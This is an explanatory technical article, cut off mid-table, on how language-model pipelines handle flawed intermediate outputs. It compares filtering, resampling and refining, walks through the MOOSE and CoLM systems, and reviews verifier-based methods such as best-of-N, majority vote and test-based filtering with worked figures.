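# Feedback loops that refine the outputs of language-model pipelines instead of filtering them

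## Pipelines, flawed outputs and the three kinds of feedback

A language-model pipeline is a program that divides a task into steps and gives each step to a language model, a system such as GPT-4 that reads text and writes text in reply. Later steps work on what earlier steps wrote. Developers build pipelines for jobs that are too long or too varied for a single prompt, such as turning a company's accounts into a written analysis. Steps make mistakes that can carry over into later ones, so the designer has to decide what the pipeline does with flawed intermediate text. It can *filter* the text, which means discarding it, or *refine* it, which means sending it back with criticism for the same step to rewrite.

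Some notation makes this exact. A pipeline consists of modules $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_n$, and module $M_i$ writes the output $o_i$:

$$o_i = M_i(x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the user's input. Most modules read only a few of the earlier outputs, and a module can be ordinary code, though it is usually a prompted language model. The symbol for criticism of $o_i$ is $f_i$. Refining means running the module again with two extra inputs, its own previous output and the criticism:

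$$o_i' = M_i(x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}, o_i, f_i)$$

Suppose a household uses three modules to plan a dinner for six. $M_1$ picks the menu, $M_2$ turns the menu into a shopping list, and $M_3$ writes a timetable for the cooking. One guest cannot eat nuts, but the menu from $M_1$ ends with a walnut cake.

### Four ways to handle a flawed output

The easiest option is to accept the menu as it stands. $M_2$ then puts walnuts on the shopping list, $M_3$ finds a slot for the cake, and the mistake is in three documents instead of one. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how often such errors survive to the final output. Their four-module pipeline extracted figures from company filings, computed changes, wrote a narrative and reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first module's output. With no checks, 60.7% of them survived into the final report. With a check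 only at the end, 58.4% survived, and with checks at every handoff, 16.2% did. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of checking early, because the end check could only flag an error, while the handoff checks also passed a correction to the next module. But the errors did get harder to detect along the way. GPT-4o, auditing without the source documents, spotted 72.0% of them in the first module's output and 50.9% in the last module's.

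Early mistakes seem to do the most damage. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) attributes most unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan from the first module. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted one error at the start of a chain of sums and counted how many later steps it spoiled. The average rose from 0.93 in a three-step chain to 4.67 in a seven-step chain. Some of that growth was inevitable because each sum needed the previous result.

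The household could also discard the menu. No guest falls ill, but the soup and the main course are lost along with the cake, and $M_2$ receives no input. Discarding therefore suits pipelines that have spare outputs. Singh and Pawar had a similar problem: in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a wrong number, the next module did not carry over the correction, which left a gap in the report where the number belonged.

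Resampling means running $M_1$ again on the same prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run usually gives a different menu. If each menu contains nuts with probability $p$, and the draws are independent, all $N$ menus contain nuts with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.5$, three draws all fail one time in eight. (Drawing $N$ outputs and keeping the one a judge or test selects is called *best-of-N*.) Resampling helps much less when the flaw comes from the module's input. If every dessert recipe in $M_1$'s input contains nuts, $p$ is 1 and so is $p^N$. Chen and colleagues found that retrying only reproduced errors that came from corrupted context, although the model recovered from every tool failure in their basic arithmetic chain by doing the sum itself.

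To refine the menu, the pipeline returns it to $M_1$ with a note saying that one guest cannot eat nuts, so $M_1$ should replace the cake and keep the rest. This preserves the good courses and gives $M_1$ a fact that was missing from its prompt. Whoever judges the menu only has to give a yes or no for discarding or resampling, but refining requires criticism that is true and specific enough to act on, and a mistaken note can spoil a good menu.

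Programmers no longer have to write these loops themselves. The library DSPy provides BestOfN for resampling and Refine for refining. As DSPy's *Output Refinement* explains, both run a module up to $N$ times and stop early once an output scores above a threshold. Refine also generates feedback on each failed attempt and passes it to the next attempt as a hint. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* describes similar options for an output that fails a check. The program can log the failure and pass the output on, withhold the output, or ask the model again with the error message in the prompt. It can also fix the output with ordinary code, such as by deleting a swear word, without calling a model again.

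### MOOSE and its task

The terms for the different kinds of feedback come from MOOSE, a pipeline for proposing social-science hypotheses. In *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) present it as an improvement on CoLM, an earlier system that generated many hypotheses and discarded the flawed ones. They reasoned that a language model that can spot a flaw can probably also suggest how to fix it.

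MOOSE takes ordinary web text, mostly news, Wikipedia pages and business reviews, and produces a list of hypotheses without being given a research question. The hypotheses should be true, new and useful to researchers. A social-science hypothesis usually describes how one variable influences another. For example, one published hypothesis in the dataset is that shop customers are more likely to pay by facial recognition if the customers before them did. Yang and colleagues split such a hypothesis into a *background* (news reports about facial-recognition payment) and an *inspiration* (the herding effect, which has its own Wikipedia page), and the creative work is in combining the two.

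Their dataset contains 50 papers published in social-science journals after January 2023. Of these, 38 are from business fields such as marketing and management, and 12 are from psychology and communication. For each paper, experts wrote down the main hypothesis, its background and its inspirations, then searched the web for passages with similar content and saved the full passages. The training data of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model used in MOOSE, ended in September 2021, so the model could not have memorized the papers.

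The text is less raw than the description suggests, though, because experts chose passages that matched the ingredients of a published hypothesis. In the main experiments, MOOSE also took backgrounds only from background passages and inspirations only from inspiration passages. When Yang and colleagues loosened this sorting, GPT-4's average novelty score fell from 3.39 to 3.23 out of 5, while validness hardly changed. They think the pipeline tended to take its inspiration from the same passage as the background. A fully unsorted corpus might be even harder to work with.

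Without feedback, MOOSE has four modules, which run in the order below. The examples come from a run of the full system on an article about blind boxes, products whose buyers do not know what is inside.

1. The **background finder** reads one web passage and extracts a research background, if it finds one. Here the background was the way sellers of blind boxes use suspense.
2. The **inspiration title finder** reads the titles of passages in the corpus and picks some that might combine well with the background. Searching titles alone keeps the cost bearable when the corpus is large.
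3. The **inspiration finder** reads the passages under those titles and extracts useful sentences. One described an experiment in which the brain's reward pathways responded most strongly to unpredictable squirts of juice and water. Another defined user-generated content.
4. The **hypothesis proposer** combines the background and the inspirations. It proposed that unboxing videos and reviews by customers sway people who are thinking of buying a blind box, younger people especially.

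Dividing the task this way did little by itself to improve human experts' scores. Yang and colleagues compared the four modules with a baseline, a single prompt that reads a chunk of the corpus and writes a hypothesis directly. In the expert scores from the first version of their paper, the four modules without feedback averaged 3.42 for validness, 2.30 for novelty and 2.66 for helpfulness, compared with 3.50, 2.28 and 2.76 for the single prompt. With about 50 hypotheses on each side, these scores are practically the same. Any gain MOOSE made over the baseline in the experts' judgment must therefore have come from the feedback.

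### Present-, past- and future-feedback

MOOSE adds three kinds of feedback to the four modules.

| Kind | Definition | Who judges | When | Who receives it | Is anything regenerated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-feedback | Criticism $f_i$ of an output $o_i$ that a checker can judge as soon as it exists | A checker, meaning a module that judges one aspect such as novelty | Right after $M_i$ writes $o_i$ | $M_i$, which wrote the output | Yes: $o_i$ |
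| Past-feedback | Criticism of an earlier module's output in the light of what a later module made of it | A module that reads the later output | After a later module $M_j$ writes $o_j$ | The earlier module $M_i$ | Yes: $o_i$ and the outputs that depend on it |
| Future-feedback | Reasons or suggestions that help a later module do its work | Nobody has to: a module explains its own choice, or an extra module makes suggestions | Before the later module $M_j$ runs | The later module $M_j$ | No |

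The walnut cake calls for present-feedback, since anyone who knows about the allergy can object as soon as the menu exists. Now suppose the menu is free of nuts but includes a roast, a gratin and a soufflé. Each dish is fine on its own, but all three need the oven at seven o'clock, at different temperatures, and this becomes clear only when $M_3$ works out the timetable. The complaint must then go back to $M_1$ as past-feedback, and the menu, shopping list and timetable all need new versions. For future-feedback, $M_1$ could note on the menu that it includes a stew because stew keeps overnight, and $M_3$ could use the note to move some cooking to the day before.

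"Past" and "future" refer to the position of the module that receives the feedback, not to where the information comes from. The inspiration title finder runs before the hypothesis proposer, so criticism of its titles is past-feedback, even though that criticism is based on a hypothesis that did not exist when the title finder ran. Yang and colleagues compare this dependence on later results with reinforcement learning, where a program may find out only many moves afterwards whether a move was good. Calling future-feedback "feedback" stretches the word a little, because no information loops back and no output is revised. Under the definition of refining above, only present-feedback and past-feedback refine outputs.

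In MOOSE, present-feedback goes to the hypothesis proposer from three checkers, one each for reality, novelty and clarity. Past-feedback goes to the inspiration title finder. Future-feedback comes from the early modules, which output reasons for their choices, and from an extra module, the hypothesis suggestor, which gives the proposer some initial ideas. The present-feedback loop runs inside the past-feedback loop. For a given background, the inner loop rewrites the hypothesis several times, then the outer loop uses the result and its criticisms to choose new titles, and the inner loop starts over. At the end of each inner loop, the latest hypothesis joins the output list regardless of the checkers' feedback. The published algorithm discards only web passages in which the background finder finds no background. MOOSE is therefore close to a pure case of refining and a useful contrast to CoLM.

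Its successors kept the idea. *MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) moved to chemistry and extended the feedback to cover significance. *MOOSE-Copilot* (An and Yang, 2026) lets a scientist write the criticism, which goes back into the prompt along with the old hypothesis. A hypothesis from the detailed stage can also lead back to the earlier exploratory stage, which is close to past-feedback.

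### How Yang and colleagues scored the hypotheses

New hypotheses cannot be graded against an answer key. MOOSE picks its own backgrounds, so its output will rarely resemble the 50 published hypotheses, and Yang and colleagues chose not to measure word overlap with them. They relied on ratings from 1 to 5 for validness, novelty and helpfulness. A 5 for validness means that the hypothesis completely reflects reality, and a 5 for novelty means that nobody has proposed it before. Helpfulness is the most demanding scale. A 5 means that researchers could publish the hypothesis without changes, and a 3 means that they would have to rebuild much of it. Yang and colleagues value novelty over validness, arguing that a new but wrong hypothesis can still give a researcher an idea.

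GPT-4 rated about 1,000 hypotheses for each version of MOOSE. Three PhD students in marketing rated a sample of 400, eight for each of 50 background passages, without knowing which method had produced each hypothesis. One student rated all 400. The other two rated 104 each, from different parts of the sample, so 208 hypotheses have two ratings and 192 have one. The reported expert scores average all the ratings, two thirds of which came from one student.

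The students agreed only loosely. Two students rating the same hypothesis gave it exactly the same score 30% of the time for validness, 34% for novelty and 36% for helpfulness. Random scoring, with all five scores equally likely, would produce 20% agreement. Most disagreements were small. On validness, where agreement was lowest, the average gap was just under one point, and the published figures imply that at least 72% of paired ratings were within a point of each other. Averages over many hypotheses can still reveal a half-point difference between two methods, but a difference of a tenth of a point in a sample of 50 is very weak evidence that one method is better.

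GPT-4 matched the experts about as well as they matched each other, with exact agreement of 49% on validness, 39% on novelty and 32% on helpfulness. Yang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 might be a fairly reliable judge, but later studies give reason to doubt this. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They also prompted three models to rate hypotheses, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any aspect. Two of the models also rated the scientists' own hypotheses, and both found the machine-written ones more novel. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that model judges were also lenient towards machine-written research questions, whose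 novelty human experts disputed.

For MOOSE, a preference for elaborate text would matter more than a general preference for machine-written text, because every version compared was machine-written. In one set of examples that Yang and colleagues print, the baseline's hypothesis is a single 17-word sentence, while the full system's is more than a hundred words long. Length could account for some of the gap between the versions' scores, whether GPT-4 or the students did the scoring.

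Nobody in the MOOSE study tested whether the hypotheses were true, either, and high ratings on paper are weak evidence that a hypothesis would hold up when tested. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas written by either experts or a language model. Afterwards, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on every measure.

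The models are also old. Nearly all the MOOSE experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and a later version of the paper added one experiment with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. By late 2026, both are many generations behind. A stronger model may write better criticism and make better use of it, but it may also make fewer of the mistakes that criticism is meant to fix, so MOOSE's results don't establish how large the gains would be with current systems.

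## Filtering: generating many outputs and discarding the flawed ones

CoLM (chain of language models), the system that MOOSE was designed to improve on, only filters its outputs. *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes how it turns facts into general rules. Given passages about Venus flytraps, pitcher plants and sundews, for example, CoLM should propose that carnivorous plants probably have a trapping structure. One module writes rules, four others check them, and CoLM discards any rule that fails a check.

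### How CoLM filters rules

The rule proposer, $M_1$, is GPT-J, a 2021 language model with 6 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the facts, a sentence template such as "If ..., then ..." and some demonstrations of the task. Each rule then goes to four checkers, which also run on GPT-J:

- $M_2$ rejects rules that contradict the facts.
- $M_3$ rejects rules that misdescribe reality. A rule can fit the facts and still be false, as the idea that the Sun orbits the Earth fits the Sun's daily path across the sky.
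- $M_4$ rejects rules that are no more general than the facts.
- $M_5$ rejects trivial rules, such as unfinished sentences or rules whose second half repeats the first.

The first three requirements come from philosophers' work on induction, and Yang and colleagues added the fourth to catch badly formed text. Each checker outputs a score between 0 and 1 rather than written criticism. It calculates the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as GPT-J's next word. The pipeline keeps a rule if each of its four scores passes the threshold set for that requirement.

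Yang and colleagues also give this procedure a Bayesian reading. The probability that a rule is valid, given the facts, is roughly

$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{facts}) \approx \underbrace{P(\text{facts}\mid\text{rule})}_{M_2 \,\times\, M_4}\;\underbrace{P(\text{rule})}_{M_3 \,\times\, M_5}$$

$M_2$ and $M_4$ take both the facts and the rule as input, and the product of their scores estimates how well the rule accounts for the facts. $M_3$ and $M_5$ take only the rule, and the product of their scores estimates how plausible the rule is by itself. Bayes' rule also divides by $P(\text{facts})$, but this is the same for every rule proposed from the same facts, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

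In practice, CoLM applies a threshold to each of the four scores instead of ranking rules by their product. If every threshold is 0.5, a rule that scores 0.6 on all four checks survives with a product of 0.13, while a rule that scores 0.99 on three checks and 0.45 on the fourth is discarded despite a product of 0.44. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding why the four checks belong together than for predicting which rules survive.

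### What the filter achieved

Before running any of the checkers, the first author labelled 846 rules written by GPT-J to test the filter. Yang and colleagues used 546 of these rules for training, 100 to help set the thresholds, and 200 for testing. They tried two forms of checker. The prompted checkers were GPT-J with instructions and examples, and the fine-tuned checkers were trained further on the 546 labelled rules.

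The published percentages imply that 90 of the 200 test rules were good and 110 bad, which is enough to calculate how many rules survived filtering. *Precision* is the share of surviving rules that are good, and *recall* is the share of good rules that survive. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Filter | Good rules kept (of 90) | Bad rules kept (of 110) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
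| None | 90 | 110 | 45.0% | 100% | 0.62 |
| All four checkers, prompted | 65 | 70 | 48.1% | 72.2% | 0.58 |
| $M_2$ alone, fine-tuned | 64 | 43 | 59.8% | 71.1% | 0.65 |
| $M_3$ alone, fine-tuned | 68 | 45 | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.67 |
| $M_4$ alone, fine-tuned | 80 | 70 | 53.3% | 88.9% | 0.67 |
| $M_5$ alone, fine-tuned | 88 | 95 | 48.1% | 97.8% | 0.65 |
| All four checkers, fine-tuned | 49 | 21 | 70.0% | 54.4% | 0.61 |

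The prompted filter was close to useless. It discarded 28% of the good rules and 36% of the bad ones, which raised precision by three percentage points, well within the noise for a sample this small. Each prompted checker was less accurate than one that always outputs yes. For example, when judging whether a rule reflects reality, $M_3$ was right 56% of the time, compared with 60% for always outputting yes. Fine-tuning raised $M_3$'s accuracy to 70.5%.

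Filtering with fine-tuned checkers improves precision by more than chance would explain, but the exact gain is uncertain. Only 70 rules passed the filter, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and every label reflects one person's judgment.

The four checkers also tended to accept the same bad rules. If the checkers' mistakes had been independent, their individual results imply that about 42 good rules and 10 bad ones would have passed all four checks, for a precision of 81%. In fact, 21 bad rules passed all four.

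F1 barely moved because it penalizes losing good rules as heavily as keeping bad ones. Yang and colleagues argue that precision matters much more here. GPT-J can easily write more rules, so low recall makes the pipeline less efficient without making its output worse. That is reasonable if the lost rules resemble the ones that survive. But a filter might consistently remove one kind of good rule, such as the surprising kind, and extra drafts would not replace those rules. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this happens.

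Some flawed rules passed the filter because no checker tested for their flaws. Yang and colleagues read 100 rules that had passed all four fine-tuned checkers. Some were true but uninformative, such as the rule that green land probably contains forests. Others were only partly true, such as the rule that a strong-smelling fruit probably tastes good, which CoLM had derived from facts about durian and similar fruit.

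Using a newer model, LLaMA-7B, in every module did not obviously help. Yang and colleagues report that the prompted checkers hardly rejected anything, and they suggest that LLaMA's rules were sounder to begin with. But the gain in word overlap with the reference rules was larger than with GPT-J's filters, which is hard to explain if the checkers removed almost nothing.

### Why more drafts do not raise precision

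Let $p$ now be the share of drafts that are good. The filter accepts a good draft with probability $t$ and a bad one with probability $f$. Out of $N$ drafts, about $Npt$ good ones and $N(1-p)f$ bad ones survive, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Npt}{Npt + N(1-p)f} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

$N$ cancels, so the number of drafts doesn't affect the expected share of survivors that are good. For the fine-tuned filter, $p = 0.45$, $t = 49/90 \approx 0.54$ and $f = 21/110 \approx 0.19$. About 35% of drafts survive, and 70% of the survivors are good. Ten times as many drafts would have produced about 490 good rules and 210 bad ones, instead of 49 and 21.

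Dividing good survivors by bad ones shows what does matter:

$$\frac{\text{good survivors}}{\text{bad survivors}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The filter affects precision only through the ratio $t/f$, which was 2.9 for the fine-tuned filter and 1.1 for the prompted one. To raise precision, a designer has to increase that ratio or improve the generator's drafts.

Filtering also requires the pipeline to generate more drafts for each good one it keeps. The average is $1/(pt)$ drafts, or about 4.1 for the fine-tuned filter, compared with $1/p$, or 2.2, when the pipeline keeps everything. If all four checkers read every draft, the pipeline also runs about 16 checks for each good draft it keeps.

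When a pipeline needs just one output, a filter can even reduce its chances of success. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability of delivering a good output when the pipeline picks at random among the accepted drafts and delivers nothing if it accepts none. In the notation above, with $s = pt + (1-p)f$ for the share of drafts that survive, it is

$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

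The fraction is the precision, which limits the chance of delivering a good rule, and the bracket is the probability that at least one draft passes the filter. If every set of facts were equally hard, CoLM's fine-tuned filter would deliver a good rule 24% of the time from one draft, 51% from three and 69% from ten. An unfiltered draft is good 45% of the time, so the filter improves on this only with three or more drafts.

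Iyengar observed the same effect in recorded attempts by an AI agent to fix real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, submitting every attempt fixed 32.5% of the bugs. When a language model first had to approve each fix, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

### Best-of-N, majority vote and tests

Other methods of choosing among drafts differ from CoLM mainly in the *verifier*, which is whatever judges the drafts. These methods are widely used. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, note that OpenAI reported majority-vote results for its o1 model, that Anthropic used best-of-N in a "high compute" mode for Claude 4, and that DeepMind's AlphaCode filtered programs by running them on test cases. An imperfect verifier limits each method in a different way.

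**Best-of-N** picks the highest-scoring draft instead of applying a threshold, so it always delivers something, even when every draft is bad. Generating more drafts can raise precision because the highest score tends to rise, which is like applying a stricter threshold. But Dorner and colleagues proved that the accuracy of best-of-N approaches a limit that depends on $p$ and on the ratio $t/f$ among the very highest scores. If some bad drafts score as high as the best good ones, generating more drafts can't eliminate the risk of picking a bad one. As the threshold rises, resampling until a draft clears it approaches the same accuracy limit, usually with fewer drafts.

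A verifier that works well with a few drafts may not work well with many. Dorner and colleagues found that, on one school mathematics question, different verifiers gave almost the same accuracy with up to three drafts, but their accuracies diverged with more. The reliability of top scores also varies by subject. Iyengar compared ways of choosing among answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One method picked the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On competition mathematics, this method was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On graduate-level science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to a judge.

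Filtering is less reliable on hard tasks. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out that if the number of good drafts stays fixed, adding more drafts can only increase the chance that a bad one is chosen and wrongly accepted. Generating more drafts usually produces more good ones, but on a hard task it may produce very few.

**Majority vote**, also called self-consistency, draws several answers and keeps the most frequent one, so it needs no separate verifier. It works if the model's mistakes are scattered enough that the correct answer is the most common. But if a model gives the correct answer, 12, in 30% of drafts and 15 in 40%, with the rest scattered, then drawing more drafts makes the vote more certain to return 15. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that, in general, the accuracy of voting converges to a limit set by the model's distribution of answers.

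That limit can be far below the share of problems for which at least one draft is correct. On 128 competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found that voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off near 43%. With up to 10,000 drafts per problem, at least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a strong verifier can pick out such correct but rare answers, which a vote cannot do. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it suits numbers but not CoLM's rules, which can express the same idea in different words.

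**Test-based filtering** is common for programs. The pipeline runs each draft on tests and discards the ones that fail. Good tests rarely reject a correct program, so $t$ is close to 1, but they often miss unusual inputs, so $f$ is above zero. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the consequences on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the filter, then ran the surviving programs on much larger sets of tests to see which were correct.

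Programs by weaker models were more likely to be wrong even after passing the filter. For several weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many programs the model wrote.

Iyengar's results are compatible with those of Stroebl and colleagues, although they seem to point the other way. Iyengar measured $f$, the chance that a wrong program passes, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the chance that a passing program is wrong. On HumanEval, 1.5% of wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. If a strong model is right 90% of the time with $f$ at 31%, a weak one is right 10% of the time with $f$ at 1.5%, and $t$ is 1 for both, the precision formula gives about 97% for the strong model and 88% for the weak one. The strong model's wrong programs are more likely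 to pass, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a pipeline should allow if a faulty program does harm. They scored a correct program as 1 and a wrong one that passed the tests as −4. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free, because tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks are solved within the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. Precision on any single task does not depend on the number of attempts. By the same scoring method, CoLM's filtered rules are worth having only if a bad rule does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a good rule does good, since 49 good rules and 21 bad ones passed the filter.

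The ceiling disappears when $f$ is zero. A proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, comes close to this because it does not accept an invalid proof. Every draft that passes is then correct, and more drafts can only help. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that in fields with automatic checks, such as formal proofs and programming, the gains from resampling carried over into better results. Without such checks, voting and trained scoring models stopped improving after several hundred drafts.

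Adding more judges is a less reliable remedy. Iyengar drew verdicts from a pool of eight language-model judges and compared one verdict with the majority of nine. On competition mathematics, nine verdicts raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio $t/f$ got slightly worse. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most judges share. On the graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes were less widely shared, and nine verdicts improved the final accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 drafts per question.

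### What filtering does well and what it wastes

Filtering does not change the text of a draft, so it cannot make a good one worse. It can still discard one, as the fine-tuned filter did with 41 of CoLM's 90 good rules.

Filtering is also fast because no draft depends on another. A pipeline can generate all the drafts at once, and CoLM's four checkers can check the same rule at the same time. With enough hardware, a thousand drafts take little longer than one. Rewriting must be done in sequence because each version builds on the last.

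Filtering wastes information about why an output was rejected. If a rule passes $M_2$, $M_4$ and $M_5$ but fails $M_3$, the scores suggest that it fits the facts, generalises and is well formed, but is false. That information could help $M_1$ correct the rule, perhaps by narrowing it to the cases where it holds. CoLM discards the scores along with the rule, so the next draft is just as likely to contain the same mistake.

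Filtering helps least when good drafts are rare. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 mathematics problems in Iyengar's data, and no filter can select a correct answer that the model doesn't produce. Drafts from a second model helped less than expected because different models tended to fail on the same problems. If the two models had failed independently, adding Gemma-7B should have raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by 5 points, but it raised it by only 1.6.

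MOOSE keeps two of CoLM's checks. Its reality checker performs the same check as $M_3$. Its novelty checker extends $M_4$, which checks whether a rule goes beyond the given facts, by checking whether a hypothesis goes beyond the existing literature. Unlike CoLM's checkers, both produce written objections.

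## Present-feedback: criticising an output at once and writing it again

In present-feedback, MOOSE sends its checkers' written objections straight back to the hypothesis proposer, which writes the hypothesis again. Yang and colleagues use present-feedback only for this module, because proposing hypotheses is so difficult. Their definition allows experts to write the criticism, but in MOOSE, language models write all of it.

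### The inner loop

Before the loop starts, MOOSE has a background $b$, some inspirations $I$ and some initial ideas $s$ from the hypothesis suggestor. It then goes through these steps:

1. The proposer writes a first draft, $h_0$, from $b$, $I$ and $s$.
2. The reality checker reads the draft and writes down where it departs from reality.
3. The novelty checker reads the draft alongside related literature and comments on whether it is new.
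4. The clarity checker comments on whether the draft is clear and detailed enough.
5. The proposer writes a new draft from $b$, $I$, $s$, the old draft and the three criticisms.
6. The pipeline repeats steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times and adds the last draft to its output list.

In symbols, if $t$ counts the rounds and $S$ is a collection of survey papers,

$$f_t = \big[\text{Reality}(h_t),\ \text{Novelty}(h_t, S),\ \text{Clarity}(h_t)\big]$$

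$$h_{t+1} = \text{Proposer}(b, I, s, h_t, f_t)$$

The proposer's prompt contains only the latest draft and the latest criticisms. If the proposer removes a flaw in the first round, its prompt for the third round no longer includes the criticism of that flaw, so it may put the flaw back.

Each round takes four model calls, three for the checkers and one for the rewrite. Four rounds therefore add 16 calls to the two that produced the suggestions and the first draft. The checkers can run at the same time, but the rewrite has to wait for all three. In the experiments that GPT-4 judged, each version of MOOSE turned about 200 first drafts into about 1,000 hypotheses, which implies about 3,200 checking and rewriting calls. Yang and colleagues did not test using those calls to produce thousands of new drafts instead.

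### From CoLM's four requirements to three checkers

CoLM had four checkers, and MOOSE has three because Yang and colleagues dropped $M_2$, which compared a rule with the given facts. They reason that a hypothesis that contradicts accurate observations also contradicts reality, so the reality checker should catch it anyway. Dropping $M_2$ saves a call in every round, but it only works if the reality checker is given the observations. In the published algorithm, the checker receives only the hypothesis, so it could easily miss a conflict with a news report that was not in the model's training data.

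Replacing generality with novelty was a substantial change because a rule can go beyond the given facts and still be common knowledge, as with CoLM's rule that carnivorous plants probably have a trapping structure. To help the novelty checker identify such rules, Yang and colleagues collected 14 survey papers and used BM25, a keyword search method, to find passages to give it.

Yang and colleagues used $M_5$ only to reject trivial rules. MOOSE replaces it with a clarity checker that also requires enough detail. Although a finished sentence will keep passing the old test, the clarity checker can always require more detail.

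### Fifteen criticisms of one hypothesis

The draft of the blind-box hypothesis claims that customers' videos and reviews sway buyers. Its second sentence adds that this content amplifies the pleasure of surprise and so increases sales. The three checkers responded with 15 numbered points for the proposer to work with.

The reality checker wrote five criticisms. The most useful is that bad reviews and disappointing unboxings could put buyers off, which would reverse the predicted effect. Two others are directed at claims the draft doesn't make, namely that customers' content affects "all younger demographics" and that it is the "most significant driver" of purchases. Another is that the hypothesis lacks empirical evidence. That is true of almost any new hypothesis, and the proposer cannot fix it by rewriting.

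The novelty checker received a literature passage about language models, which has nothing to do with blind boxes. It called the passage unrelated but still rated the hypothesis as novel, so it can only have based that rating on the inspirations and on whatever the model had learned about marketing research. The checker then listed four ways to make the hypothesis more novel, such as studying brand loyalty or comparing product categories, but these are mostly ideas for further studies.

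The irrelevant passage was probably not an isolated case. Yang and colleagues report that the keyword search rarely found closely related text, and they suspect this made the checker call too many hypotheses new. When they removed the surveys, GPT-4's average novelty score rose slightly, from 3.390 to 3.431, while validness fell from 3.916 to 3.889. These differences are too small to prove much, but they give no sign that the literature improved novelty.

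The clarity checker recommended adding an age range, naming the platforms and stating how much the videos increase the likelihood of a purchase. The size of that increase isn't in the background or the inspirations, so a proposer that followed the advice would have to make it up.

Yang and colleagues do not print the rewritten hypothesis. An invented revision might read: "Among buyers aged 18 to 34, watching a delighted customer open a blind box increases the intention to buy one, and watching a disappointed customer reduces it." This version uses the reality checker's best objection and two of the clarity checker's requests, and leaves out the rest of their feedback. It is also easier to test than the draft.

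A proposer that tried to satisfy all 15 points would write something much longer. Some of MOOSE's published hypotheses look as if they were written that way. One predicts donations to crowdfunding campaigns from personalized storytelling, influencers, trust indicators, emotional appeal, the timing of requests and perceived risk. It scored 4.5 out of 5 on all three scales, and one of the experts praised it as comprehensive. Some of that credit is fair, since a good social-science hypothesis often states when an effect weakens or reverses. But a list of six influences is harder to test than a single claim.

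### What the rounds achieved

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the drafts after each round. The scores below are averages over three versions of MOOSE: one with neither future- nor past-feedback, one with only future-feedback, and one with both.

| Rounds | Validness, gpt-3.5-turbo | Novelty, gpt-3.5-turbo | Helpfulness, gpt-3.5-turbo | Validness, Claude 3 Opus | Novelty, Claude 3 Opus | Helpfulness, Claude 3 Opus |
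|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.823 | 3.114 | 3.809 | 3.793 | 3.683 | 3.870 |
| 1 | 3.918 | 3.199 | 3.900 | 3.896 | 3.804 | 3.937 |
| 2 | 3.951 | 3.293 | 3.956 | 3.961 | 3.730 | 3.939 |
| 3 | 3.969 | 3.270 | 3.962 | 3.983 | 3.809 | 3.946 |
| 4 | 3.970 | 3.329 | 3.951 | 3.980 | 3.757 | 3.930 |

The gains are modest and come early. With gpt-3.5-turbo, validness rose by 0.15 over four rounds, and nearly two thirds of that came from the first round. Novelty rose by 0.22, and helpfulness peaked after three rounds. With Claude 3 Opus, novelty moved up and down after the first round and ended only 0.07 above its starting point. Claude's first drafts also scored higher for novelty, as judged by GPT-4, than anything gpt-3.5-turbo wrote after four rounds and 16 extra calls.

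The experts saw a larger effect. These figures come from a later version of the paper, whose averages differ slightly from the first version's.

| Version | Rounds | Validness | Novelty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past- or future-feedback | 0 | 3.342 | 2.382 | 2.500 |
| No past- or future-feedback | 2 | 3.539 | 2.803 | 2.934 |
| No past- or future-feedback | 4 | 3.500 | 2.855 | 3.026 |
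| Full MOOSE | 0 | 3.224 | 2.737 | 2.855 |
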